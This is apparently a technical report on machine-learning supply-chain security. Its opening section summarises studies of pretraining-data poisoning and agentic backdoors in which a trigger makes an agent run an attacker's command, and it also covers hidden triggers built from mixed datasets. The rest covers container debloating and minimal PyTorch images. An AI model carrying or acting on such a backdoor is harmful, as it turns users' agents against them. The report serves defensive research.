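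In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is for somebody who can only post public comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a comment aimed at a random page reaches the training data:

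0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is a lot for a person but feasible for automated software. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, where anti-bot measures could lower the chance of success. They also tested only one set of filters, and a large AI company may use stricter ones.

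Whether the poison survives later training seems to depend on what the attacker wants the model to learn. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over a rival. Poisoning 0.1% of the training text shifted the preference of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Smaller models kept more of the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as agents that run commands, poisoning only the first stage of training. The backdoor, which made the agent issue an attacker's command, survived all the later stages and was strongest in the largest model. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent issued the command at least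 once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. It performed as well as a clean model on ordinary tasks, so normal testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

In a single run with much less poison (2,500 documents) and a different trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 attempts for each. The gibberish experiment had a far stronger effect with a tenth as many documents, so we can't assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor in every model. But even a low success rate could be dangerous in an agent that thousands of people use.

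### Why testing a dataset by itself can fail

Before mixing a new dataset with other data, a cautious team might train a small test model on it and look for strange behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a dataset can pass such a test and still cause harm later.

Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on the combined lists answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not.

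Their explanation is that the name Michael appears in every poisoned example, so those examples alone don't teach the model that the name matters. The clean examples have the same format but lack both the name and the influence of the German instruction, and this contrast teaches the model to connect the two. The clean data has to be similar to the poisoned data for this to work, and unrelated instructions alone did not produce the effect.

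The same thing happened with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with a prompt asking for it. When trained only on these examples, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, about the same as before training. When most of the training set was clean examples, the rate rose to 15.7%. A team should therefore test the final mixture as well as each dataset, although it would still have to guess which prompt triggers the behaviour.

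### Why scanners and smaller images don't help

A poisoned document has no package name or version for a scanner to match, and no update can fix it. After training, its influence is spread across the model's weights, and the document itself isn't on the server.

Removing unused files from the container image doesn't change the weights either. It might limit what a poisoned agent can do, for example if the image has no shell, but many agents need a shell for their normal work. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, restricting its permissions and asking a person to approve risky actions. These measures can work even if nobody knows that the model is poisoned or what triggers the harmful behavior.

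### Bills of materials for models and datasets

An ordinary SBOM lists software packages, but the two main formats can now describe models and datasets too. CycloneDX added both in 2023, in version 1.5. Its entry for a model can include the task, architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. SPDX followed in 2024 with version 3.0, which has fields for a dataset's size and known biases, and for how its makers collect, process and update the data. Draft government guidance that CISA published in 2025 also added a hash for each component to the minimum contents of an SBOM.

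Software can fill in only some of these fields:

| Information | Who can supply it | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version and hash of a dataset | A tool with access to the files | Detects later changes |
| Original sources and collection dates | The dataset's maker | Shows whether the data came from a source that later proved bad |
| Filtering and other processing | The dataset's maker | Helps a reviewer judge how easily poison could get through |
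| Datasets used to train a model | The model's maker | Identifies the models that a bad dataset affects |

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't check the last three, so the document is only as reliable as the people who wrote it. The model's maker may not know all the sources, or may prefer not to reveal them.

Experience with hashes suggests that many entries will be incomplete or go unused. Of the 13 datasets that Carlini and colleagues list, only FaceScrub and PubFig had cryptographic hashes of their images before the researchers contacted the maintainers, and only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. Three of the 13 came out after the researchers first published their warning, and none of those had hashes.

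Datasets also have something like transitive dependencies. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from the larger LAION-2B-en. If a model's bill of materials lists only LAION-Aesthetics, a search for models affected by a problem in LAION-2B-en will miss that model. A complete record would let an organisation find affected models quickly, but the organisation would then have to retrain or replace them, which costs far more than updating a package.

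## Removing unused files and code from machine-learning containers

Debloating means deleting whatever a workload never uses. Zhang and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology debloated 15 machine-learning containers and counted the known vulnerabilities that remained.

Their numbers are out of date because the images are from 2020 to 2022 and contain TensorFlow 2.4 or 2.6, or PyTorch 1.11 or 1.12. The vLLM release of May 2026 requires PyTorch 2.11. But most debloating tools still select what to delete by monitoring a sample workload.

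### Deleting every file that a workload does not open

The containers came from TensorFlow, PyTorch and Nvidia images. Seven trained a model, four tuned an existing one, and four served one to users. The researchers treated each container as follows:

1. They ran its job and logged the system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel, for example to open a file.
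2. They listed every file that the job had accessed.
3. They deleted all the other files from the image.
4. They checked that the smaller container could still do the job.

The tool Cimplifier missed some of the files that complex workloads opened, so it had to be improved before it was used. Another tool, DockerSlim, deleted GPU libraries that the programs needed, which broke the containers.

The bloat degree of a container is the share of its size that debloating removes. If s is the original size and s′ is the size afterwards, it is

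d = (s − s′) / s.

One container used the official PyTorch image to tune BERT, an early language model, on a question-answering dataset. Removing unused files and code shrank it from 8.52 GB to 1.74 GB, so d = (8.52 − 1.74) / 8.52 = 0.80. Its count of known vulnerabilities fell from 390 to 20. Tuning took 230 minutes instead of 232, and the model reached the same 84% accuracy.

This was the highest bloat degree in the study. The lowest was 36%, for a TensorFlow container that trained an image-segmentation model, and 13 of the 15 containers were above 50%. The researchers report accuracy comparisons for three containers, including one that trained a model for 13 days, and accuracy did not change in any of them. Debloated containers were also quicker to deploy, mainly because there was less to download. The largest container, at 15.1 GB, took 216 seconds to download and start before debloating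 and 59 seconds afterwards.

The bloat degree depends on the workload as well as the image. The TensorFlow image with the 36% result had a bloat degree of 65% when it was used to tune BERT.

### Where the bloat and the vulnerabilities were

Zhang and colleagues also measured bloat package by package. For a package p, the bloat degree is

d_p = size(F_p ∩ B) / size(F_p),

where F_p is the set of files in the package and B is the set of files that debloating deleted from the container. Nvidia's cuDNN library took up about 1.55 GB. In several containers the workload mostly used one 155 KB file from it, a thin layer that passes calls on to the rest of the library. That gives a bloat degree of about 0.9999.

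The 30 packages with the most bloat were all machine-learning packages, and 27 of them were for GPUs. However, most known vulnerabilities were in general system packages, which are much smaller. Removing bloat from a container that served an image classifier with TensorFlow cut its size by 53% and its known vulnerabilities by 99%, from 887 to 8.

The package linux-libc-dev accounted for 462 of those 887 findings. It takes up less than 5 MB and contains header files, which describe the Linux kernel's interface and are used to compile C programs. Ubuntu builds the package from the same source code as its kernel, so a scanner can report the kernel's flaws as flaws in the package. But a container runs on the host's kernel, so deleting the headers removed more than half of the findings while hardly reducing the risk. Excluding this package, the findings still fell from 425 to 8. The package with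 the next most findings was the encryption library libssl1.1, with 18, and flaws in it can be serious.

Zhang and colleagues ask whether machine-learning packages have so few known vulnerabilities because they are more secure or because people have examined them less. Their data suggest that scrutiny matters a lot. The scanner reported 218 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow 2.6.0 and one in PyTorch 1.12.1. People had probably searched TensorFlow harder or reported more of what they found, since PyTorch was surely not 200 times safer. The long disclosure delays that Liu and colleagues measured also suggest that the 2022 images contained flaws nobody had catalogued yet.

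### Most critical vulnerabilities remained

A scanner may report far fewer vulnerabilities than a debloated container has. The two scanners in the study, Grype and Trivy, rely on the system's records of installed packages, which debloating can delete because a machine-learning job doesn't need to open them. Zhang and colleagues instead scanned the original container and checked whether the files behind each finding were still present after debloating. *ORCA* (2025) recommends keeping the package records in the final image so that scanners can read the image.

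The number of known vulnerabilities fell by 66% to 99%, depending on the container. Adding up the results for all 15 shows a large difference by severity:

| Severity | Findings before | Findings after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 250 | 197 | 21% |
| High | 2,219 | 1,270 | 43% |
| Medium | 11,953 | 2,343 | 80% |
| Low | 4,620 | 875 | 81% |
| Negligible | 935 | 28 | 97% |
| All | 19,977 | 4,713 | 76% |

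The total of 19,977 counts many flaws more than once. The 15 containers came from eight images, and four containers used the same TensorFlow image, so its 1,612 findings are counted four times. Counting each image once gives about 12,800 findings, which still include many duplicates because different images contain the same system packages.

Nearly four-fifths of the critical findings remained, although these are the ones an operator would most like to remove. In one Nvidia container for BERT, the number fell only from 66 to 54. A finding remained only if the container still had an affected file, so most critical findings involved software that the workloads used, though an attacker could not necessarily exploit all of them.

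Updating the images would probably also have removed many of the findings. The 2020 TensorFlow image had 1,612 findings and the 2022 PyTorch image had 390, and age may explain much of the difference. The study compared debloated containers only with the old originals, so it doesn't show how much debloating adds when images are kept up to date. An update can also fix a flaw in a file that the workload needs, which file-level debloating can't do.

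### Removing unused code from GPU libraries

A file-level tool must keep an entire library even if the workload uses only one function in it. In the debloated containers, up to 40 large library files made up 80% of the remaining size. *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) introduces Negativa-ML, which shrinks such files by removing unused code inside them.

GPU code takes up 729 of the 841 MB in PyTorch's main GPU library. Programmers call a function that runs on a GPU a kernel, which has nothing to do with the Linux kernel. Nvidia does not publish how its libraries arrange compiled kernels, so the researchers had to work out the structure themselves. Negativa-ML handles GPU code in four steps:

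1. **Record the kernels.** Before a program can start a kernel, Nvidia's driver software has to look it up by name with a function called `cuModuleGetFunction`. This happens once per kernel, however often the kernel runs. Negativa-ML intercepts the call and notes the name.
2. **Find their blocks.** The compiler packs kernels into blocks called cubins. Negativa-ML lists the contents of each block and looks for the recorded names. A kernel can also start other kernels directly on the GPU, which the first step misses, but the compiler puts those in the same block. Keeping the whole block therefore keeps them too.
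3. **Check the hardware.** The header of each block identifies the GPU architecture it was compiled for. Negativa-ML keeps a block only if it matches the GPU in use and contains a recorded kernel.
4. **Blank the rest.** The tool overwrites the other blocks with zeros and adjusts the file so that the remaining code still loads at its original memory addresses.

More than 80% of the blocks that Negativa-ML removed in each workload were compiled for GPU architectures other than the one in use. One PyTorch library contained code for six architectures. If a library like that had one block for matrix multiplication and one for convolution for each architecture, and the workload only multiplied matrices, Negativa-ML would keep one of the twelve blocks. Of the eleven it removed, ten would be for other architectures and one would be for the right GPU but unused. Developers could avoid much of this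 bloat by compiling the library for one architecture, without having to trace a workload.

Negativa-ML also removes unused CPU functions. Zhang and Ali-Eldin tested it on ten workloads with PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM and Transformers. It reduced the total size of the libraries by 40% to 55%, their GPU code by 66% to 75%, and their CPU code by 46% to 72%. The effect on memory and speed varied much more:

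| Workload | Original size of libraries | Size reduction | Less peak main memory | Less peak GPU memory | Less run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, small image model, inference | 3,569 MB | 55% | 74.6% | 69.6% | 44.6% |
| TensorFlow, translation model, training | 2,727 MB | 42% | 13.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| vLLM, Llama 2, inference | 3,884 MB | 48% | 11.8% | 2.1% | 12.7% |

Debloating saved an average of 2.6 seconds by reducing the code loaded at startup. That is a large share of an 8-second job like the one in the first row, but a negligible share of the running time of a server that runs for weeks. The memory savings also depend on how the software loads GPU code. On a newer GPU with lazy loading, which loads each kernel only when the program needs it, debloating vLLM saved 0.3% of main memory and no measurable GPU memory.

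These results don't show whether debloating improves security, because the researchers did not count vulnerabilities or try to attack the debloated libraries. Much of what Negativa-ML removed was code for GPUs that the machine didn't have, which an attacker could hardly have run anyway. The unused CPU functions are more plausible targets, but a scanner that reads version numbers would still find the same version of PyTorch and report the same vulnerabilities, even if Negativa-ML had blanked every faulty function.

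### Making unused code stop the program

The OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed shows how removing unused code might improve security. The flaw was in an optional feature that most users didn't need, but their copies of the library included it and attackers could reach it. Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2026) give this example in *MergeShuffle*, which describes their newer tool for rebuilding libraries without the source code.

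MergeShuffle takes a list of the parts of a library to keep and overwrites everything else with the byte value CC. On ordinary Intel and AMD processors, this is a breakpoint instruction, which normally stops a program that isn't running under a debugger. If MergeShuffle had blanked the faulty code in OpenSSL, an attempt to exploit Heartbleed would probably have crashed the server instead of leaking its memory, and a crash does much less harm than stolen keys.

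The tool then makes the file smaller. Each part of the library needs an entry in a table that tells the operating system where to load it, and a long table slows down loading. MergeShuffle therefore joins parts that are separated by no more than a chosen gap, g, even though this keeps some unused space between them in memory. It then moves the parts closer together in the file. Linux loads files in pages, often of 4,096 bytes, so each part must keep its position within a page:

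new start ≡ old start (mod page size).

A part that begins at byte 20,500 is 20 bytes into its page. It can move to byte 4,116, which is also 20 bytes into a page, but not to byte 4,100. Finding the most compact order is a version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, so the tool finds a good approximation instead.

MergeShuffle made libraries up to 60% smaller and reduced memory use by up to 16% and run time by up to 32%. In his doctoral thesis, Zhang also reports up to 79% fewer gadgets, which are short pieces of existing code that an attacker can chain together after exploiting a memory error. Gadget count is closer to a measure of security than size or speed is, but an attacker may need only a few suitable gadgets, so removing most of them doesn't necessarily prevent an attack.

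### BLAFS and files that come back on demand

Cimplifier and SlimToolKit (formerly DockerSlim) start tracing after a container has started, so they can miss files opened during startup, which is when machine-learning containers often load their CUDA libraries. *BLAFS* (Zhang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by building the tracing into the container's file system.

BLAFS adds an empty layer on top of the image's existing ones. When the container reads a file, BLAFS moves it to the new layer. After the workload has run, the operator deletes the old layers and the unread files left in them. If an image has four files of 1, 2, 3 and 4 MB and the container reads the first two, the debloated image is 3 MB.

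The researchers tested BLAFS on the 20 most downloaded application containers on Docker Hub, a public container registry, and on two machine-learning containers from Amazon. After debloating with BLAFS, all 22 still worked on the workloads used to debloat them, compared with 7 for Cimplifier and 8 for SlimToolKit. BLAFS shrank the PyTorch container from 16.8 GB to 2.9 GB and the TensorFlow container from 11.0 GB to 1.7 GB.

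The vulnerability results resemble those of the earlier study. In four Nvidia machine-learning images, total findings fell 67%, from 7,809 to 2,566, but critical findings fell only 19%, from 138 to 112. This evidence isn't fully independent, because the earlier study seems to have used at least two of the same images.

BLAFS can also restore a deleted file. An optional layer at the bottom of the file system keeps a list of everything in the original image. If the program requests a file that is on the list but no longer in the container, BLAFS downloads it from remote storage. This prevents most breakage from missing files, but it adds a delay when the container first needs one.

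Downloading deleted files on demand also removes much of the security benefit of deleting them. An intruder who tries to start a deleted shell would presumably cause BLAFS to download it. The remote storage also becomes another source of code that the operator has to protect. BLAFS therefore has a security-hardened mode with downloads turned off, which the researchers used for their vulnerability counts. In this mode, a request for a missing file fails, and BLAFS can alert the operator. The alert might be the first sign of an intruder, or it might mean that the workload needed the file.

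### Malicious code counts as used

Debloating by tracing would not have removed the malware in the LiteLLM attacks from an infected image. A tool that keeps every file the sample workload opens would have kept the startup hook in version 1.82.8, and the infected gateway file in version 1.82.7 if the workload imported it.

A debloated container might still have limited the damage. Malware that relies on a command-line tool to send out stolen data would fail if that tool were gone. But Python can open network connections by itself, and a gateway needs that ability to work. Debloating also doesn't remove the provider keys that the gateway needs. Tracing can remove a malicious package that stays inactive during the sample run and has no startup hook, since nothing opens its files. But this would happen only by chance, and the package might already have stolen secrets from the machine that built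 the image.

### When a workload needs something that is gone

The main objection to debloating is that a sample run can't cover everything a program may need to do. A server might open one file only when a disk is full, or call one function only for an unusual request. If the sample run didn't include such a case, the tool deletes that file or function, and the server may fail months later when the case arises.

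In the study of 15 containers, Zhang and colleagues reply that this matters less for machine learning, where each container normally does one job, so a training run is enough to debloat a training container. That describes many organisations reasonably well, but the group's later test of BLAFS shows that "training" is too broad to count as one job.

For that test, the researchers debloated the PyTorch and TensorFlow containers from Amazon by training an image-recognition model. They then ran four other jobs in each container, most of them also training or data-loading tasks:

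| Container | Other jobs that worked | Jobs that worked when BLAFS kept whole packages | Extra size from keeping whole packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 63.8% |
| TensorFlow | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 54.4% |

Five of the eight jobs failed because files were missing. All eight worked when BLAFS used a more cautious rule that keeps an entire Python package, and everything it depends on, if the sample run opens any file in the package. Even with the extra files, the PyTorch container would be about 4.8 GB, less than a third of its original size. This seems a good trade for most teams, although the extra packages may bring back some known vulnerabilities. The rule covers only Python packages, and the researchers do not claim that it prevents every failure.

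Removing code inside libraries makes a container even more specific to its workload. Zhang and Ali-Eldin compared the functions that different workloads used in PyTorch's main GPU library with a measure called Jaccard similarity. For two sets A and B, it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

or the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. Inference with a small image model and with Llama 2 had a similarity of 0.74 for CPU functions but only 0.08 for GPU kernels. In other words, of every 100 kernels that at least one of the two workloads used, only 8 were common to both. An operator who replaces the model would therefore have to debloat the library again. Moving to another type of GPU could cause a failure as well, because Negativa-ML deletes the code for other architectures.

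A missing file or kernel often produces an obvious error, but missing CPU code can be harder to notice. Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, tested eight tools that remove code from programs. They first removed unneeded code from 11 ordinary programs by hand to determine what the tools should keep. In the mkdir command, for example, they kept 2,967 of 5,673 lines to preserve one way of creating folders, including the error handling it needs. Two researchers did this separately for every program, and their results agreed closely.

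Tools that rely on sample runs removed up to 94% of the code that should have stayed. They often deleted error handling, because it is hard to trigger in a test. They also removed code that stops parallel tasks from interfering with each other, and a program without that code can pass its tests and then freeze or crash under heavy load. Some of the deletions created exploitable vulnerabilities.

This test covered general utilities and a web server, and did not include Negativa-ML or MergeShuffle, so the 94% figure does not apply directly to machine learning. But those two tools also depend on somebody correctly identifying the code a workload needs. Model servers handle many requests in parallel, which is where missing coordination code does the most harm. Bilal and colleagues found that tools that analyse a program without running it cause less breakage but leave much more bloat.

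Even with a good sample run, a debloating tool will delete code that the run used if its tracer misses functions. Zhang compared RTrace, a tracer he developed, with four existing ones on 21 applications. He used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed functions and false detections and is 1 for a perfect result. RTrace scored at least 0.92 on every test, while the best existing tracer reached 0.74.

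Sample runs can also leave data in the image. Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2023) found in *The Cure is in the Cause* that SlimToolKit saved changes made during the run, so a debloated database container still held the records that the test had inserted. A team that debloats a model server with real prompts should check that the image doesn't contain them before publishing it.

Debloating is probably best suited to a server that runs one fixed model on one type of GPU. The sample run should include normal traffic, malformed requests, heavy load, a restart and a lost network connection. The team would have to repeat the process for each new version of the software, and new versions of vLLM come out often. Negativa-ML took only about 12 minutes to debloat vLLM, but testing the result takes longer.

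For services that run many copies of the same container, the BLAFS paper suggests keeping one copy of the original and sending it any request that fails in a debloated copy because of a missing file. This keeps the service working, but the original still has all its vulnerabilities, and an attacker could reach it by finding a request that needs a deleted file.

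## Minimal and distroless images for PyTorch

Debloating deletes files from a finished image if a sample run did not open them. A team can also choose which packages to put in the image when building it. The team then has a complete package list that scanners can read, and it doesn't have to guess from a sample run which files matter. This is coarser than debloating because each package goes in whole, even if the server uses only a small part of it.

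### Building in two stages

Installing Python software takes tools that a running server does not need, such as pip, a C compiler and header files. If the same image installs and runs the software, these tools stay in it, and deleting them in a later layer only hides them. A multi-stage build avoids this by installing the software in a build stage, then copying only the program and its runtime dependencies into a final stage that starts from a fresh base image. The operator ships only the final stage.

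NVIDIA publishes recipes of this kind for several programming languages. This sketch adapts the Python one to a small PyTorch server:

```dockerfile
FROM debian:12-slim AS build
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y --no-install-recommends python3-venv
RUN python3 -m venv /venv
COPY requirements.lock /
RUN /venv/bin/pip install --require-hashes -r /requirements.lock
RUN /venv/bin/pip uninstall -y pip

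FROM gcr.io/distroless/python3-debian12
COPY --from=build /venv /venv
COPY server.py model.safetensors /app/
USER nonroot
ENTRYPOINT ["/venv/bin/python3", "/app/server.py"]
```

1. The build stage starts from a small Debian image and creates a virtual environment, a folder that holds one set of Python packages.
2. Pip installs PyTorch and the other packages in the lock file, and rejects any file whose checksum does not match.
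3. Pip then removes itself. Nvidia's recipe leaves out this step and copies the whole virtual environment, so its "distroless" image ends up with a package installer.
4. The second `FROM` line starts the final stage from Google's distroless Python image. The next two lines copy in the packages, the server program and the model weights.
5. The last two lines switch from root to an ordinary user and start Python directly, without a shell.

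Both stages use Debian 12 because the virtual environment links to the Python interpreter instead of containing a copy. If the build stage had a different version of Python in a different folder, the image would build without errors but fail to start.

The official PyTorch image already works this way. In GitVerse's *Dockerfile*, a copy of the official file from October 2025, the build stage contains compilers, CMake and Git, and the final stage receives one folder of finished software. PyTorch's developers also publish larger "devel" images with development tools, which some teams probably run in production without needing to. For PyTorch 2.11.0 with CUDA 12.6, the runtime image takes up 7.06 GB, a third of the devel image's 21.29 GB, according to a Chinese mirror site's page *docker.io/pytorch/pytorch:2.3.1-cuda12.1-cudnn8-runtime linux/amd64* (2025). Teams can switch by changing "devel"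 to "runtime" in the image's name.

### Choosing a base image

The base image determines which system tools and C library the final image has. The C library provides basic functions, such as opening files and reserving memory, to almost every program. Most Linux distributions use the GNU version, glibc, but Alpine uses a smaller one called musl.

| Base image | Contents | C library | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
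| Full Debian or Ubuntu | Shell, package manager and common utilities | glibc | The distribution issues fixes, and somebody has to rebuild the image to get them |
| Slim Debian | Mostly the same tools, without documentation and other extras | glibc | As for full Debian |
| Alpine | Package manager and BusyBox, one small program that replaces many utilities | musl | Alpine issues fixes, and somebody has to rebuild |
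| Google's distroless | Debian packages for one type of program, without a shell or package manager | glibc in the Python image | Google's project rebuilds with Debian's fixes |
| Wolfi-based | Only the packages the builder chooses | glibc | Chainguard rebuilds its images nightly |
| Docker Hardened | Debian or Alpine packages, without most tools at run time | glibc or musl | Docker rebuilds the images when fixes arrive |

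Wolfi is a Linux distribution without a kernel, which Chainguard designed for containers.

Alpine often suits machine learning badly because it uses the musl C library, while PyTorch's standard Linux wheels and Nvidia's CUDA libraries need glibc. Compiled Python packages are built for a specific C library, and the wheel's file name includes a label for it: "manylinux" for glibc or "musllinux" for musl. On Alpine, pip skips the PyTorch wheels and reports that it can't find a matching version. Alpine's attraction is that it does well in scans. Trend Micro's *Enhancing Cloud Security by Reducing Container Images Through Distroless Techniques* counted 96 packages in the official Debian image in 2022 and found no known vulnerabilities in Alpine's.

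If a package also comes as source code, pip may try to compile it instead, which takes time, requires compilers and produces a build that few other people have tested. Compatibility layers can run some glibc programs on Alpine, but PyTorch's developers are unlikely to help with the problems that come from running PyTorch on one. A slim Debian image or a distroless image based on Debian or Wolfi is normally a better choice.

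### Three causes of a low count

Chainguard says its images have short vulnerability lists because they contain less software, the company rebuilds them every night with the latest fixes, and it publishes advisories that scanners can use to identify findings that are already fixed or do not apply. Only the first reason relates to minimality, since the supplier of a full Debian image could also rebuild it nightly and publish advisories.

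Suppose an ordinary image has 200 packages and 100 scanner findings. Leaving out 120 packages removes 45 findings, updating the remaining packages removes 40 more, and advisories mark 10 of the last 15 as not applicable, so a scan of the new image reports 5. The supplier might credit the whole drop to the smaller image, but leaving out packages accounts for less than half of it. That share also depends on the order of the steps, because updating every package first would already have removed some of the 45 findings.

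To measure the effect of minimality alone, a team could rebuild the ordinary image with every available update, build the minimal one on the same day, and scan both with the same tool and with advisories turned off. Sellers' published PyTorch comparisons do not do this.

Container images that haven't been updated recently tend to have many more known vulnerabilities. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) scanned 52,895 widely used images and found a median of 414 vulnerabilities in those updated within the past year and 1,085 in older ones. Neglected images may also contain more software, so age may not explain the whole gap. But known vulnerabilities can accumulate even in an unchanged image, as people find flaws in the software it contains. Chainguard demonstrates this with an October 2024 build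 of its Java image, which has many more findings than the current one.

Even a newly built image can contain old packages. PyTorch's developers built their 2.6.0 image on 29 January 2025 using an Ubuntu layer from 11 September 2024, 20 weeks earlier. The recipe adds three system packages but does not update those already in the Ubuntu layer. That layer was two days old when the 2.3.1 image was built and six weeks old when the 2.9.1 image was built. A team that builds on the official image can install the available updates in its own layer, which takes little work and does not require a new supplier.

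Hardened images also need this care. *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch*, on repo1.dso.mil, lists 33 new findings from the US Defense Department's monitoring of its own hardened image for PyTorch 2.6.0, a version that had reached end of life.

Rebuilding may matter more than minimality for the worst flaws. Kapelinski and colleagues list the ten packages that most often had known vulnerabilities in their scans. A package list that Chainguard published for its PyTorch 2.7.1 image shows which of these a minimal image can do without:

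| Package | Scanned images in which it had a critical finding | In Chainguard's image |
|---|---|---|
| zlib (compression) | 28,695 | Yes |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 27,479 | Yes |
| curl (downloads) | 18,309 | No |
| expat (XML files) | 16,282 | Yes |
| systemd (system services) | 3,476 | No |
| ncurses (text display) | 1,440 | Yes |
| Bash (shell) | 19 | No |
| util-linux (system utilities) | 14 | One library from it |
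| tar (archives) | 0 | No |
| coreutils (basic commands) | 0 | No |

The minimal image leaves out only one of the four packages with the most critical findings, because Python depends on the other three. Some of the other software it leaves out, such as Bash and tar, is useful to an intruder but rarely has critical flaws. The debloating results were similar, with most critical findings remaining.

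Fast rebuilding also carries a risk, because a supplier that takes in every new release overnight may take in a compromised one. Chainguard builds its packages from source, which protects against malicious uploads like those in the March attack on LiteLLM, but not against malicious source code. An operator who pins the image to avoid a bad build has to remember to update the pin.

### How the PyTorch images compare

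Most published comparisons come from companies that sell minimal images. The main exception for PyTorch is the mirror site, which scanned some official images with Trivy. *pytorch:2.1.2 cuda12.1 cudnn8 runtime* (2025) covers an image from December 2023, and *docker.io/pytorch/pytorch:2.6.0-cuda12.4-cudnn9-runtime linux/amd64* (2025) covers one that was four weeks old when scanned. The sellers' figures come from *Beyond Zero*, a conference talk by three Chainguard employees (Fernandez, Hegde and Smyth, 2024), and from the *pytorch* product pages of Minimus and Chainguard.

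| Image | Date of figures | Scanner | Packages | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, latest build at the time | 2024 | Not stated | About 200 | 1 | 5 | 40 | Over 50 |
| Chainguard | 2024 | Not stated | About 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Official 2.1.2 | 10 January 2025 | Trivy | Not stated | 1 | 41 | 1,724 | 110 |
| Official 2.6.0 | 27 February 2025 | Trivy | Not stated | 0 | 1 | 689 | 68 |
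| Minimus | 26 September 2026 | Not stated | 44 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Chainguard | November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

None of these sources gives the scanner's version. Chainguard's 2026 list has one further finding without a severity rating. Minimus counts 245 packages in the official image of September 2026. Minimus's 44 packages and Chainguard's 75 may not be comparable, because suppliers can divide the same software into packages differently.

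The two minimal images have fewer findings, but it is unclear how much safer they are. The official 2.6.0 image has 689 medium findings but only one high and no critical ones. Many of the 689 probably come from the Linux kernel headers, which also inflated the count in one of the debloating tests. The official recipe installs development packages for two picture formats, and on Ubuntu these packages bring in the headers.

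Chainguard's list for November 2026 has seven findings, although the same page advertises "CVE-free container images". The only high finding is in SQLite, a small database library. Five of the others are in Python and one is in Perl, another scripting language. The list for Chainguard's *pytorch-fips*, a version with government-approved encryption, has two high findings, in SQLite and glibc. Minimus' four findings are all in Python. PyTorch cannot run without most of the software left in these images, so the suppliers have to wait for a fix or write one.

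### Thirty critical flaws or one

Two versions of the abstract for the 2024 talk give different vulnerability counts for the official image. PyVideo's *Beyond Zero* lists 30 critical and 256 high vulnerabilities, while Chainguard's otherwise nearly identical version lists 1 critical and 5 high. The PyVideo text describes the talk as upcoming and Chainguard's describes it as past, so the larger figures are probably older.

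Neither version gives a tag, a date or a scanner, so readers can't be sure what changed. A newer image may explain part of the gap. PyTorch's developers moved from Ubuntu 20.04 to 22.04 between their December 2023 and June 2024 images. If the first abstract used an image from before the move and the second used the latest build, the count would have fallen even without a minimal image.

Age alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, though. When Trivy scanned the December 2023 image after nearly 13 months, it found 1 critical and 41 high vulnerabilities, far fewer than the speakers' 30 and 256. The speakers may have started with an even older tag or a larger devel image, or they may have changed scanners. Scanners take severity ratings from different sources, and Ubuntu can rate a flaw medium when NVD rates it critical. Kapelinski and colleagues ran three vulnerability scanners on every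 image, and all three agreed on only 2.7% of the distinct findings.

The severe findings add up to 286 in one abstract and 6 in the other, a 48-fold difference, although both call the image they scanned the official PyTorch image. A seller could make a minimal image look good by comparing its latest build with an old tag of the official image. A fair comparison needs the digest of each image, the PyTorch and CUDA versions, the scanner and its version, and the date of its vulnerability database.

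Docker claims that its hardened images reduce vulnerabilities by up to 95%, but this is a best case and isn't specific to PyTorch. Docker also accuses unnamed competitors of using their own scoring systems and downgrading vulnerabilities. Docker has a commercial interest in making this accusation, but it is another reason to scan a candidate image independently before adopting it.

### The size that CUDA leaves

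Removing the operating system saves very little space in a PyTorch image. The mirror's page *docker.io/pytorch/pytorch:2.9.1-cuda12.6-cudnn9-runtime linux/amd64* (2026) gives the size of each layer in an official image from November 2025:

| Layer | Size |
|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04 | 78 MB |
| Extra system packages | 26 MB |
| Python, PyTorch and CUDA libraries | 7,020 MB |

The two system layers, Ubuntu and the extra packages, make up 1.5% of the image, so replacing them with a distroless base would shrink it by at most that much. Choosing a different CUDA version can save far more. The PyTorch 2.11.0 runtime image takes up 7.06 GB with CUDA 12.6 and 5.59 GB with CUDA 13.0, a difference of about fourteen times the size of those two layers. The operator first has to check that the host's driver supports the newer version.

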